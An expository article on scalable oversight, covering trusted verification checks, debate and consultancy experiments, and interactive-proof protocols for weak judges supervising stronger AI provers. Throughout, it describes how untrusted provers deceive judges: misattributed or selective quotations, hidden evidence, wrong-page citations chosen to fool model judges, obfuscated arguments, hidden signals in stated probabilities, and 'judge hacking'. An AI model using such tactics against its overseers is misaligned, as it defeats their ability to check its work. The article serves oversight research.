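# Trusted Verification Primitives in AI Oversight Protocols

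## What a weak judge takes on faith

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker AI model. The supervisor has less time, knowledge or computing power than the system whose work it must accept or reject. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the supervisor may also be unable to reproduce the reasoning it assesses. A partial remedy is to give the supervisor a few tests that take little time or computing power and whose results it can rely on without trusting the system. For example, software can search a source for a quotation, run a program, put a proof through a proof checker or open a cited page. Such a test is called a trusted check, or verification primitive.

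In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people and language models act as judges, answering questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two other language models, both with the full text, argued for opposite answers. These models could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation.

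One question was what the character Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are visitors to Earth who tell each other why they came. Paul is doing research for a meat trust whose customers eat humanoid flesh, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. One model argued, correctly, that Paul was looking for a source of protein. Its opponent quoted the narrator's lines about thrill tourists and attributed them to Paul. Both quotations appear word for word in the story, so both passed verification. The human judge noticed that no verified text showed who was speaking, but chose the wrong answer at 55% confidence because the opponent's statement was "fully highlighted as a quote".

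The software correctly confirmed that the quoted words appear in the story, but the two models disagreed only about who spoke them. The model with the right answer kept quoting Paul's reply without the line just before it, in which the narrator asks him a question. Including that line would have settled the disagreement.

The *judge* is the weaker person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. The *prover* is the stronger, untrusted system that supplies the answer and the support for it. "Untrusted" means that the judge has no way to know whether the prover is honest. In a *debate*, two provers, called debaters, argue against each other before the judge. In a *consultancy*, a single prover argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the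 consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts from even odds and learns nothing from which answer the consultant favours. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true.

### Five questions about the support for an answer

A judge who accepts an answer because of the evidence behind it is relying on a favourable reply to each of these questions:

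- Does the evidence exist as presented?
- Does it bear on the claim?
- Has the prover left out anything material?
- Does the conclusion follow?
- Is the claim that the judge checked the same as the claim in the original question?

The Tangier debate went wrong on the words "as presented" because the quotation was real but the attribution was false. Other transcripts from Khan and colleagues show the remaining ways to go wrong. In one, a debater claimed that a boy called Eddie taught his friend Teena about isotopes during a hike, and quoted his explanation as evidence. Eddie gives that explanation later, at dinner, so the quotation was accurate and correctly attributed but had no bearing on what happened during the hike. The opposing debater pointed out the order of events, and the judge chose correctly.

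Omission is harder to catch. In another story, Haron Gorka is a visitor from another star, and nobody in town has heard of him. A consultant argued that he was staying in town under a false name, and supported this with genuine quotations from puzzled townspeople. It never quoted the line saying his people had travelled between stars for centuries. The judge asked whether he might be an interstellar visitor, got no useful evidence, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. As Khan and colleagues note, a judge in this position cannot tell an honest consultant with no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is hiding it. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

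An inference can also be unsound when the evidence is genuine and relevant. A character called Conners rebukes a colleague for getting a senator's secretary drunk, and a consultant concluded that the senator had reprimanded Conners. The judge asked twice for a passage showing this. The consultant had none and could only say that the scene "implies" it, so the judge rejected the answer with 85% confidence.

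The match between the checked claim and the original question matters most when a check needs the claim in a special form, and proof checkers are the clearest case. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the kernel of the proof language Lean certifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement. It does not certify that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim in ordinary language, which is called statement fidelity.

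Legal researchers draw similar distinctions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, separates fabrication, where the cited authority does not exist, from misrepresentation, where it exists but does not support the proposition. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of citations in Chinese legal research reports, scores existence, fidelity and applicability separately.

The table sets the five questions against four common checks. "Citation audit" here means an automatic lookup of each cited work, without anyone reading it.

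| Question | Quotation match | Code run | Proof checker | Citation audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence exist as presented? | The words, yes; the speaker and setting, no | Yes: the program gives this output on this input | Yes: the proof is valid | Partly: a hit shows that the work exists, but a miss may be a gap in the database |
| Does it bear on the claim? | No | For the inputs tried | For the formal statement | No |
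| Has the prover left out anything material? | No | No: untried inputs may fail | For the formal statement, nothing can be missing | No |
| Does the conclusion follow? | No | For the inputs tried | Yes, from the stated assumptions | No |
| Is the checked claim the one in the original question? | No | No | No | No |

The proof checker settles far more than the other three, but only after someone has translated the question into formal language. None of the four checks settles the last row. The citation audit is less reliable than it looks, even for checking whether a cited work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic lookup matched blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The lookup could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases, and it could not check whether a real work supports the claim.

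### What makes a check trusted

A judge can rely on a check if it has three properties. It must be reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it on the same material gets the same result. It must be outside the prover's control, because a quotation match is worthless if the prover can edit the text being searched. And it must take less work than producing the answer, because otherwise the judge could do the work alone. For example, a judge with time to read a whole story would not need debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, where the stories averaged about 27,700 characters and debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story per round.

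These properties make a result dependable but not necessarily informative. A check that every answer passes can be perfectly reproducible, independent and easy to run. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adds the condition that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover answers. In the paper's example, a conference organiser receives a long schedule from a language model, along with the claim that it contains no conflicts. The schedule has to meet *J* speaker and room requirements. If the organiser picks one requirement uniformly at random and compares it with fixed records, a schedule that breaks any requirement fails with probability at least 1/*J*. With 40 requirements, that is at least a 2.5% chance per check, and the model can't lower it. The guarantee depends on the organiser making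 the random choice, because a model that chose which requirement to display could always display one that the schedule meets.

Computer scientists describe a verification procedure by its completeness (a correct answer can pass) and its soundness (a wrong answer passes only with small probability, whatever the prover does). A quotation match is sound for the claim "these words are in the source", but it doesn't guarantee soundness for the claim that the words are supposed to support.

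### Asking another model about support

The obvious way to fill the gaps in the table is to ask a separate language model whether the source supports the claim. This takes little compute and the prover need not control the model, but the model is doing the same task as a judge and makes the same kinds of errors.

Verma measured those errors by corrupting real legal citations. When the cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the errors. When only the page number within the same case was changed, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. The models tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, whether or not it supported the proposition. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Some of those misses may be fair, since a neighbouring page can also support the claim.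 Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time on court opinions, so labelling noise is too small to explain the gap between wrong-case and wrong-page detection. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, 61%, but it also rejected 35% of the valid citations.

Other measurements vary widely. *GANDR* (2026), a system for generating legal answers, uses a fixed rule to test whether citations resolve and a language model to test whether they support the claim. The model's four-way verdicts matched human labels only 45.8% of the time, although the model and humans often agreed that a claim lacked support but differed on the category. The model judge in *LegalCiteTrust* did much better, with a kappa of 0.82 against expert labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A model can therefore be a useful judge of support on some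 material, but it is hard to know in advance which material.

Better evidence helps a model judge only if the evidence is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), model judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force. With a correct publisher's record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the experimenters deleted links from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the replaced documents than when they had only the texts, and they usually didn't mention the gap. A model can also misread a complete text. In the experiment behind the blog post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a model acting as a fact-checker had to check whether a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention any dispute. The model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed".

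Adding more models to a panel of judges helps less than their number suggests, because models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

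High average accuracy would not be enough for Zhang and colleagues, because a prover can look for the cases that a model gets wrong. A model-based checker qualifies only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use. Nobody has such a bound for checking whether a source supports a claim. Giving the model tools does not change this. The results of searching, running code and matching quotations may be trustworthy, but the model still chooses what to check and interprets the results. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which covers model judges that gather their own evidence, warns that a verdict may "appear well supported despite failures in its evidence trace".

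### How far a passed check should move the judge

Suppose a judge starts at even odds, as in consultancy, and that provers can find a matching quotation for 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones. Among 100 true and 100 false answers, 90 true ones and 10 false ones arrive with a verified quotation. An answer that has one is therefore true 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

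odds after the check = odds before × (pass rate for true answers ÷ pass rate for false answers) = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 9 to 1.

Now suppose the prover is selective. It searches the whole source for anything that could pass as support, and finds a matching quotation for 60% of false answers. The judge then receives 90 true answers and 60 false ones with verified quotations, so its confidence should reach only 60%. The matching software is identical in both cases and has made no mistake in either, but a prover with a wrong answer can now pass the check more easily.

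In the Tangier debate, both sides had a quotation that passed verification. The two results cancel out, so the judge should have stayed at 50% on that evidence. The mistaken debater quoted the same passage in all three rounds, which added no evidence after the first.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's judgment. In Verma's test on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 approved about 96% of valid citations, 64% of citations with the wrong page, and 1% of citations to an unrelated case. If a citation is as likely to be valid as not, the model's approval raises the probability that it is valid to 99% when the only possible error is an unrelated case, but only to 60% when the only possible error is a wrong page. A prover that knows this and wants to deceive the judge will cite the right case with the wrong page.

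A failed check also needs careful interpretation. With the numbers above, an answer without a matching quotation has a 10% chance of being true when the prover is unselective and a 20% chance when it is selective. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, which compare a response with a reference answer, are almost always right when they accept but reject 7–14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting or notation.

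The judge therefore needs to know how often false answers pass, and that rate depends on the prover as much as on the check. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model-based checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. For the organiser's random spot check, probability theory gives an upper bound on the rate that holds against any prover. There is no such bound for a matched quotation, and the only way to estimate the rate is to have capable provers defend wrong answers and count how often they succeed.

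## Reducing a long argument to one step the judge can check

The conference organiser's random spot check is a small example of an *interactive proof*, a type of protocol introduced in 1985. The prover and the judge exchange messages, and the judge then accepts or rejects the claim. During the exchange, the judge may make random choices that the prover cannot predict. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), completeness means that an honest prover can make the judge accept a true claim with probability 1, and soundness means that no prover can make the judge accept a false claim with probability above δ, the soundness error.

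One spot check on a schedule with 40 requirements has a soundness error of 97.5%, and an organiser who wants to bring it down to 5% has to check 38 of the 40. Other protocols do far better. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge with polynomial computing time can check any computation that fits in polynomial memory, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

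Shamir's method needs exact rules for every step of the computation. Nobody can write down exact rules for deciding whether a contract clause is fair, so theorists model human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Shamir's result fails for computations that consult an oracle, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof can handle all such computations efficiently. If the final answer depends on every oracle reply, the judge has to check them all.

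A second prover changes the situation because it can tell the judge where to look.

### Halving the dispute

For example, a language model might go through 1,024 expense claims in order and keep a running total of the tax-deductible ones. At each step, it decides whether the next expense is deductible and, if so, adds it to the total so far. The decision calls for human judgment. The prover announces a final total that is $50 too high because it counted expense 700, which is not deductible. Its opponent has redone the work and knows the correct running totals. The judge has time to look at one expense.

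The prover must first state the running total after expense 512, the halfway point. The opponent then says which half contains the error, and the two sides repeat the procedure on that half.

| Round | Prover states the total after expense | Is that total right? | Opponent disputes expenses | Steps left in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 | 256 |
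| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 | 1 |

After ten rounds, the judge has the total after expense 699, the total the prover claims after expense 700, and the expense itself. The judge decides that the expense is not deductible, so the prover loses.

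A dishonest prover cannot avoid detection by lying about a midpoint. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct total and ends at a wrong one, so at least one of its halves must contain a wrong step. A false midpoint only moves the dispute to the other half. A dishonest opponent cannot defeat an honest prover, because all the prover's totals are correct and the last step will be too, whichever halves the opponent picks. A computation of a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

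### Limits on computing time and human judgments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the general form of this procedure and the amount of computation each party needs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who originally proposed debate, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side needs only polynomial time to win against a dishonest side with unlimited time. The judge needs much less time than either.

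The paper also gives a faster version called *cross-examination*. The prover writes out every step at once, the opponent names one step, and the judge reads only the entries that step depends on. In the expense example, the prover would list all 1,024 totals and the opponent would reply "700". The rules also let each side question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

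The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, for a computation that takes *T* steps, uses memory *S*, and makes oracle queries of length *l*.

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest debater's time | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* |
| Judge's time | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* |
| Judge's oracle queries | At most one | At most one |

Only the judge's queries use human time. The debaters also need to know what a person would say at each step, but they predict this from their training. After training, the developers can run the debate without human judgments and trust the prover's answer as long as the opponent raises no objection.

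People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper has a second protocol in which the prover states probabilities. In one example, the prover reviews studies of caffeine and learning, leaves one out as methodologically flawed, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, raters look at that study, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

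This protocol works only if small changes in the raters' probabilities have a limited effect on the final result. If every such probability moves by some small amount, the probability of the final answer must move by at most *K* times as much. The number of queries then grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the computation. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol still has the judge draw 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples of the disputed answer, or about 20 million. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60%, which repeated debates can raise. A practical version would need much better constants or weaker guarantees.

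Doubly-efficient debate also requires the prover to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. For a long contract, the prover would have to justify every passage, even though the judge will check only one justification.

### How many bits the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the individual bits that the judge reads from the input and the debate transcript, a smaller unit than a human judgment. They call the smallest number of bits that suffices for a problem its *debate query complexity*.

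Their cross-examination lemma applies to any debate in which the judge follows a fixed procedure. Engineers can write such a procedure as a circuit, a network of *m* logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The judge doesn't run the circuit. The first debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge then reads the following:

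- the number of the gate, which takes log₂ *m* bits
- the gate's claimed output, which is one bit
- the gate's two inputs, which are two bits

The judge reads log₂(*m*) + 3 bits in total. For a circuit of *m* = 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, that is 23 bits, 20 of which are the gate's number. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

The paper's main theorem states that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer may also use a polynomial amount of advice prepared beforehand, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown that debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide everything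 in PSPACE. According to the new theorem, a judge who can settle a problem by reading a polynomial-length debate could also settle it by reading a tiny part of a longer one.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^*q* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, *q* must therefore be at least about log₂ *n*. Letting the judge make random choices reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

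The paper gives around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, which is close to the lower bound. The actual number depends on the judge's procedure. For example, if the circuit has *n*² gates, the lemma gives 43 queries.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's circuit, but nobody has a circuit for a human judge. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic limit holds if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge is an opaque language model, or the procedure includes questions about human values. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since checking a logic gate is trivial but deciding whether an expense is deductible may take an hour.

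### Flaws that neither side can find

In the expense example, the halving procedure works only because the opponent can redo all 1,024 steps. Otherwise, the opponent could not tell which half to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and described a problem with them in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few flawed steps, so that both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither knew where the flaws were. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

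Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, because there are none below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of those two statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one, round after round, would be factoring the number, and no efficient method for that is known.

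The method for ordinary subjects is similar. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that sub-claim, then breaks it down in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

Random checks seldom expose a long argument with one flawed step. If one step in 1,024 is flawed, 100 random checks find it less than 10% of the time. The judge also can't reject every long argument alleged to contain a flaw that no one has located, because a dishonest opponent can make that allegation against any honest argument. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments were also long, with around 30 steps when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with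 the honest debater on a single step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, which gives the opponent an easier task. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that sub-claim until the last level, where a human judgment replaces the estimate. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

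Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true sub-claim, where the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error is at most one point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw, and the estimator can still rate the overall claim as false.

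An honest prover is sure to come out ahead only if it can answer every sub-claim in its own argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

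The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover cannot find a stable argument for it. The expense total is an example, since one wrong decision changes it. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³ for each sub-claim, or about a billion for ten sub-claims. The protection against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions and depends on an estimator that has adapted to the particular prover. The 2026 version changes the definition of stability to repair an error that three of the authors found in the original main theorem.

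### Sampling in proportion to what matters

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues there. If the claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false sub-claim, even if the opponent doesn't know which ones are false.

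A claim might depend on what the majority of 99 papers found. If the prover says 66 papers support it and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or misreported, and checking one at random finds a bad paper about a quarter of the time. If the prover says only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. With a limit of ρ = 4, the second argument loses because it is too sensitive.

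With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. Catching a false claim with 95% probability takes 191 runs, each ending in one human judgment. With 99 sub-claims at every split, checking every sub-claim at the lowest level would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments.

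This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

Li and colleagues also prove that, as long as human judgment is a black box, any protocol of this kind requires the opponent and the judge together to make at least on the order of ρ^*d* queries for an argument with *d* levels. In the expense example, each halving rests on the claim that both halves are right. An error in either half makes that claim false, so ρ = 2. With ten levels, the bound is on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, about one for each step. Halving reduces the judge's work only because the opponent has already checked the steps.

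### Returning to a single prover

Debate relies on two models of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic and go back to a single prover. Their main protocols are for *robust* computations, meaning those whose final answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's replies are wrong.

In the most efficient of these protocols, the prover commits to a list of every question to the oracle and every reply by sending a cryptographic fingerprint, which would reveal any later change to the list. It then proves, with standard cryptographic tools, that the list leads to its answer. The judge picks a few entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If ε is 5%, a prover with a wrong answer must have falsified more than 5% of the list, so 59 random checks expose it with 95% probability, however long the list is.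 The guarantee covers only provers with polynomial computing time, because a prover with unlimited time could forge the fingerprint.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But robustness is a demanding condition. Li and colleagues point out that it is a special case of low sensitivity, so the expense total isn't robust either. The prover and judge must also agree on an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can develop an argument as they go.

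Neither approach controls what else the judge comes to believe. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a prover has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly with evidence chosen to hint at neglect.

The paper studies this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where the prover states probabilities. A prover can signal its hidden message by shifting each stated probability slightly in one direction. Shifts smaller than 1/(2,400*K*) barely affect who wins, but the information they carry adds up over many steps. The paper's remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average drift over a window of recent steps. A 256-step window can catch shifts of about 1/(2,400*K*), but smaller shifts need longer windows and more work from the judge. The remedy works only against persistent shifts in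 one direction.

### When the oracle is wrong

The theorems about debate with human judgments define the correct answer as the one that follows from the oracle's replies, so the oracle cannot be wrong, even though people can be. If raters regularly accept a type of expense that the law excludes, the "correct" total will include it, and a debater who defends the legally correct total will lose.

Random errors are the easier kind to handle, because the judge can ask many raters. But they can still make a protocol unreliable if it rejects a claim after a single loss. If the human judgment at the end of each run wrongly goes against an honest prover 1% of the time, the prover has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. The judge would have to compare rates of loss instead, which takes many more runs.

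As with panels of models, asking more people doesn't help with errors that most of them share. If 60% of people get a question wrong, the majority of a panel of five gets it wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. A dishonest prover can look for such questions. Halving and cross-examination make the whole verdict depend on one step, and the prover decides where to put the false one. If people misjudge 1% of the 1,024 expenses, the prover has about ten places to put it where they would miss it.

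Several recent papers treat human bias as a practical threat to oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Its experiments add deliberately biasing rhetoric to debates with known answers. They include only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed a model judge, so the results do not measure how often bias decides an ordinary debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the main finding stated in its title and uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems that learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. It tests panels of three to seven judges, who either vote independently or deliberate first.

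The blog post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that the procedure a debate is meant to carry out must give safe results even when the people consulted are systematically wrong. This procedure determines when to consult people, how to train them and whether to use counterarguments. Debate can show that the prover followed the procedure, but it cannot make a bad procedure safe.

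In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some limited set of questions. Stability gives a partial answer for errors that are rare at every point in the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most 64 between the lowest sub-claims and the conclusion. If people have a 0.1% chance of being wrong about each of the lowest sub-claims, the conclusion has at most a 6.4% chance of being wrong. At 1% the bound is 64%, which is too weak to be useful.

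## Checking quotations in a debate

Experiments with debate give the judge a small amount of evidence that neither debater can fake. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals cannot be a lie. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Language models of the time could not hold a proper argument, so this earliest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, with single pixels as the evidence.

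### The pixel game

In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see an image of a digit that is initially hidden from the judge. Each debater names the digit it will argue for, and only one is right. They then take turns revealing pixels until the judge has four or six. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, picks whichever of the two named digits better fits the revealed pixels. The dishonest debater can choose misleading pixels but can't alter them.

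The table shows how often the judge got the digit right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, digits not named in advance | Debate, digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the debaters don't name their digits, the judge chooses among all ten, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the dishonest debater, which can change its claim as the pixels appear. Naming the digits prevents such changes and raises accuracy by about 25 points with four pixels. It also lets the judge ignore the other eight digits. The test was still demanding, because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about each picture. Both debaters used a search algorithm that could try out moves on the judge, so the results approximate strong play on both sides.

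Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that belong to the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't refute a false 8 by revealing empty background where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotations have the same limitation, since a debater can't quote something that is missing from a story.

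An accompanying post, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a version for people, who argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters may lie, and each may reveal only one pixel per game. One pixel is enough to check many claims, because if Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that spot and win. If he lets her claim stand, he is in effect admitting that it is true. OpenAI staff played the game informally and found that the honest debater tended to win.

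### How the quotation tool works

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, applied the idea to text. Language models argued about a passage that the judge could not see, and software checked their quotations. Khan and colleagues built a similar tool, the one that passed both quotations in the Tangier debate. It works as follows:

1. The debater puts each quotation between tags.
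2. The software strips the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and converts both to lower case.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it does not. It ignores any quotation without tags.
5. The judge, who has instructions to trust only verified quotations, reads the labelled argument.

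The debaters also see the labels in later rounds, and their instructions encourage them to point out when an opponent has offered no direct quotations.

Under this rule, a quotation fails if it has one wrong word or joins two separate passages with an ellipsis. Radhakrishnan accepted that an innocent slip would get the same label as a fabrication. The rule is more lenient about punctuation. If a character in the story asks "You took the money?", a debater can quote the line as "You took the money." and the quotation will pass, even though the change turns a question into a statement.

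The experimenters also had to prevent debaters from quoting so much that the judge could simply read the story. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round. Michael and colleagues limited quotations to 250 characters per turn. Radhakrishnan set no limit but monitored the amount of quoted text during training, and it stayed roughly constant.

The labels help only if the judge acts on them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite being instructed not to. Developers could have the software delete unverified quotations before the judge reads the argument, but a debater could still put the same invented words in its own prose. Weaker debaters in these experiments made up more quotations than stronger ones, so the labels were most useful against the least persuasive models.

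### Results with hidden stories

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and judges were unlikely to know them. The researchers kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time, but fewer than half of readers with 45 seconds, had answered correctly. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

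GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants. To make it more persuasive, the experimenters generated 16 versions of each argument and had another copy of the model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. In the main human test, 21 people made 953 judgments about 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
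| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | About 89% |

The bottom right figure comes from the dataset's original readers, but Khan and colleagues expect people would score higher on the questions selected for the study. For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy barely helped.

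Human judges also knew fairly well when they were right. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they gave at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgments were correct. Letting them question the debaters did not raise their accuracy. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%. Model judges were consistently overconfident. They also favoured longer arguments, and sometimes changed their verdict when the experimenters changed only the order of the answers.

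Khan and colleagues found that as models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Selecting for persuasive arguments helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. If the pattern holds, developers who don't know the right answers could still improve judges' accuracy by training debaters to win.

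Radhakrishnan tried such training with versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and earned a reward based on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge trained at the same time on questions with known answers. After 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, so the advantage from reading the arguments grew from about 6 points to 11. But stronger debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate, so this experiment gives little support to the trend Khan and colleagues found.

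### Quotations with and without argument

Software can check the quotations in a debater's turn but not the prose arguments. To test the effect of each, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, well above the combined format, and lowest with arguments alone. They attribute this to prose making it easier to lie, which mostly helps the side with the wrong answer. They still used the combined format in their main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

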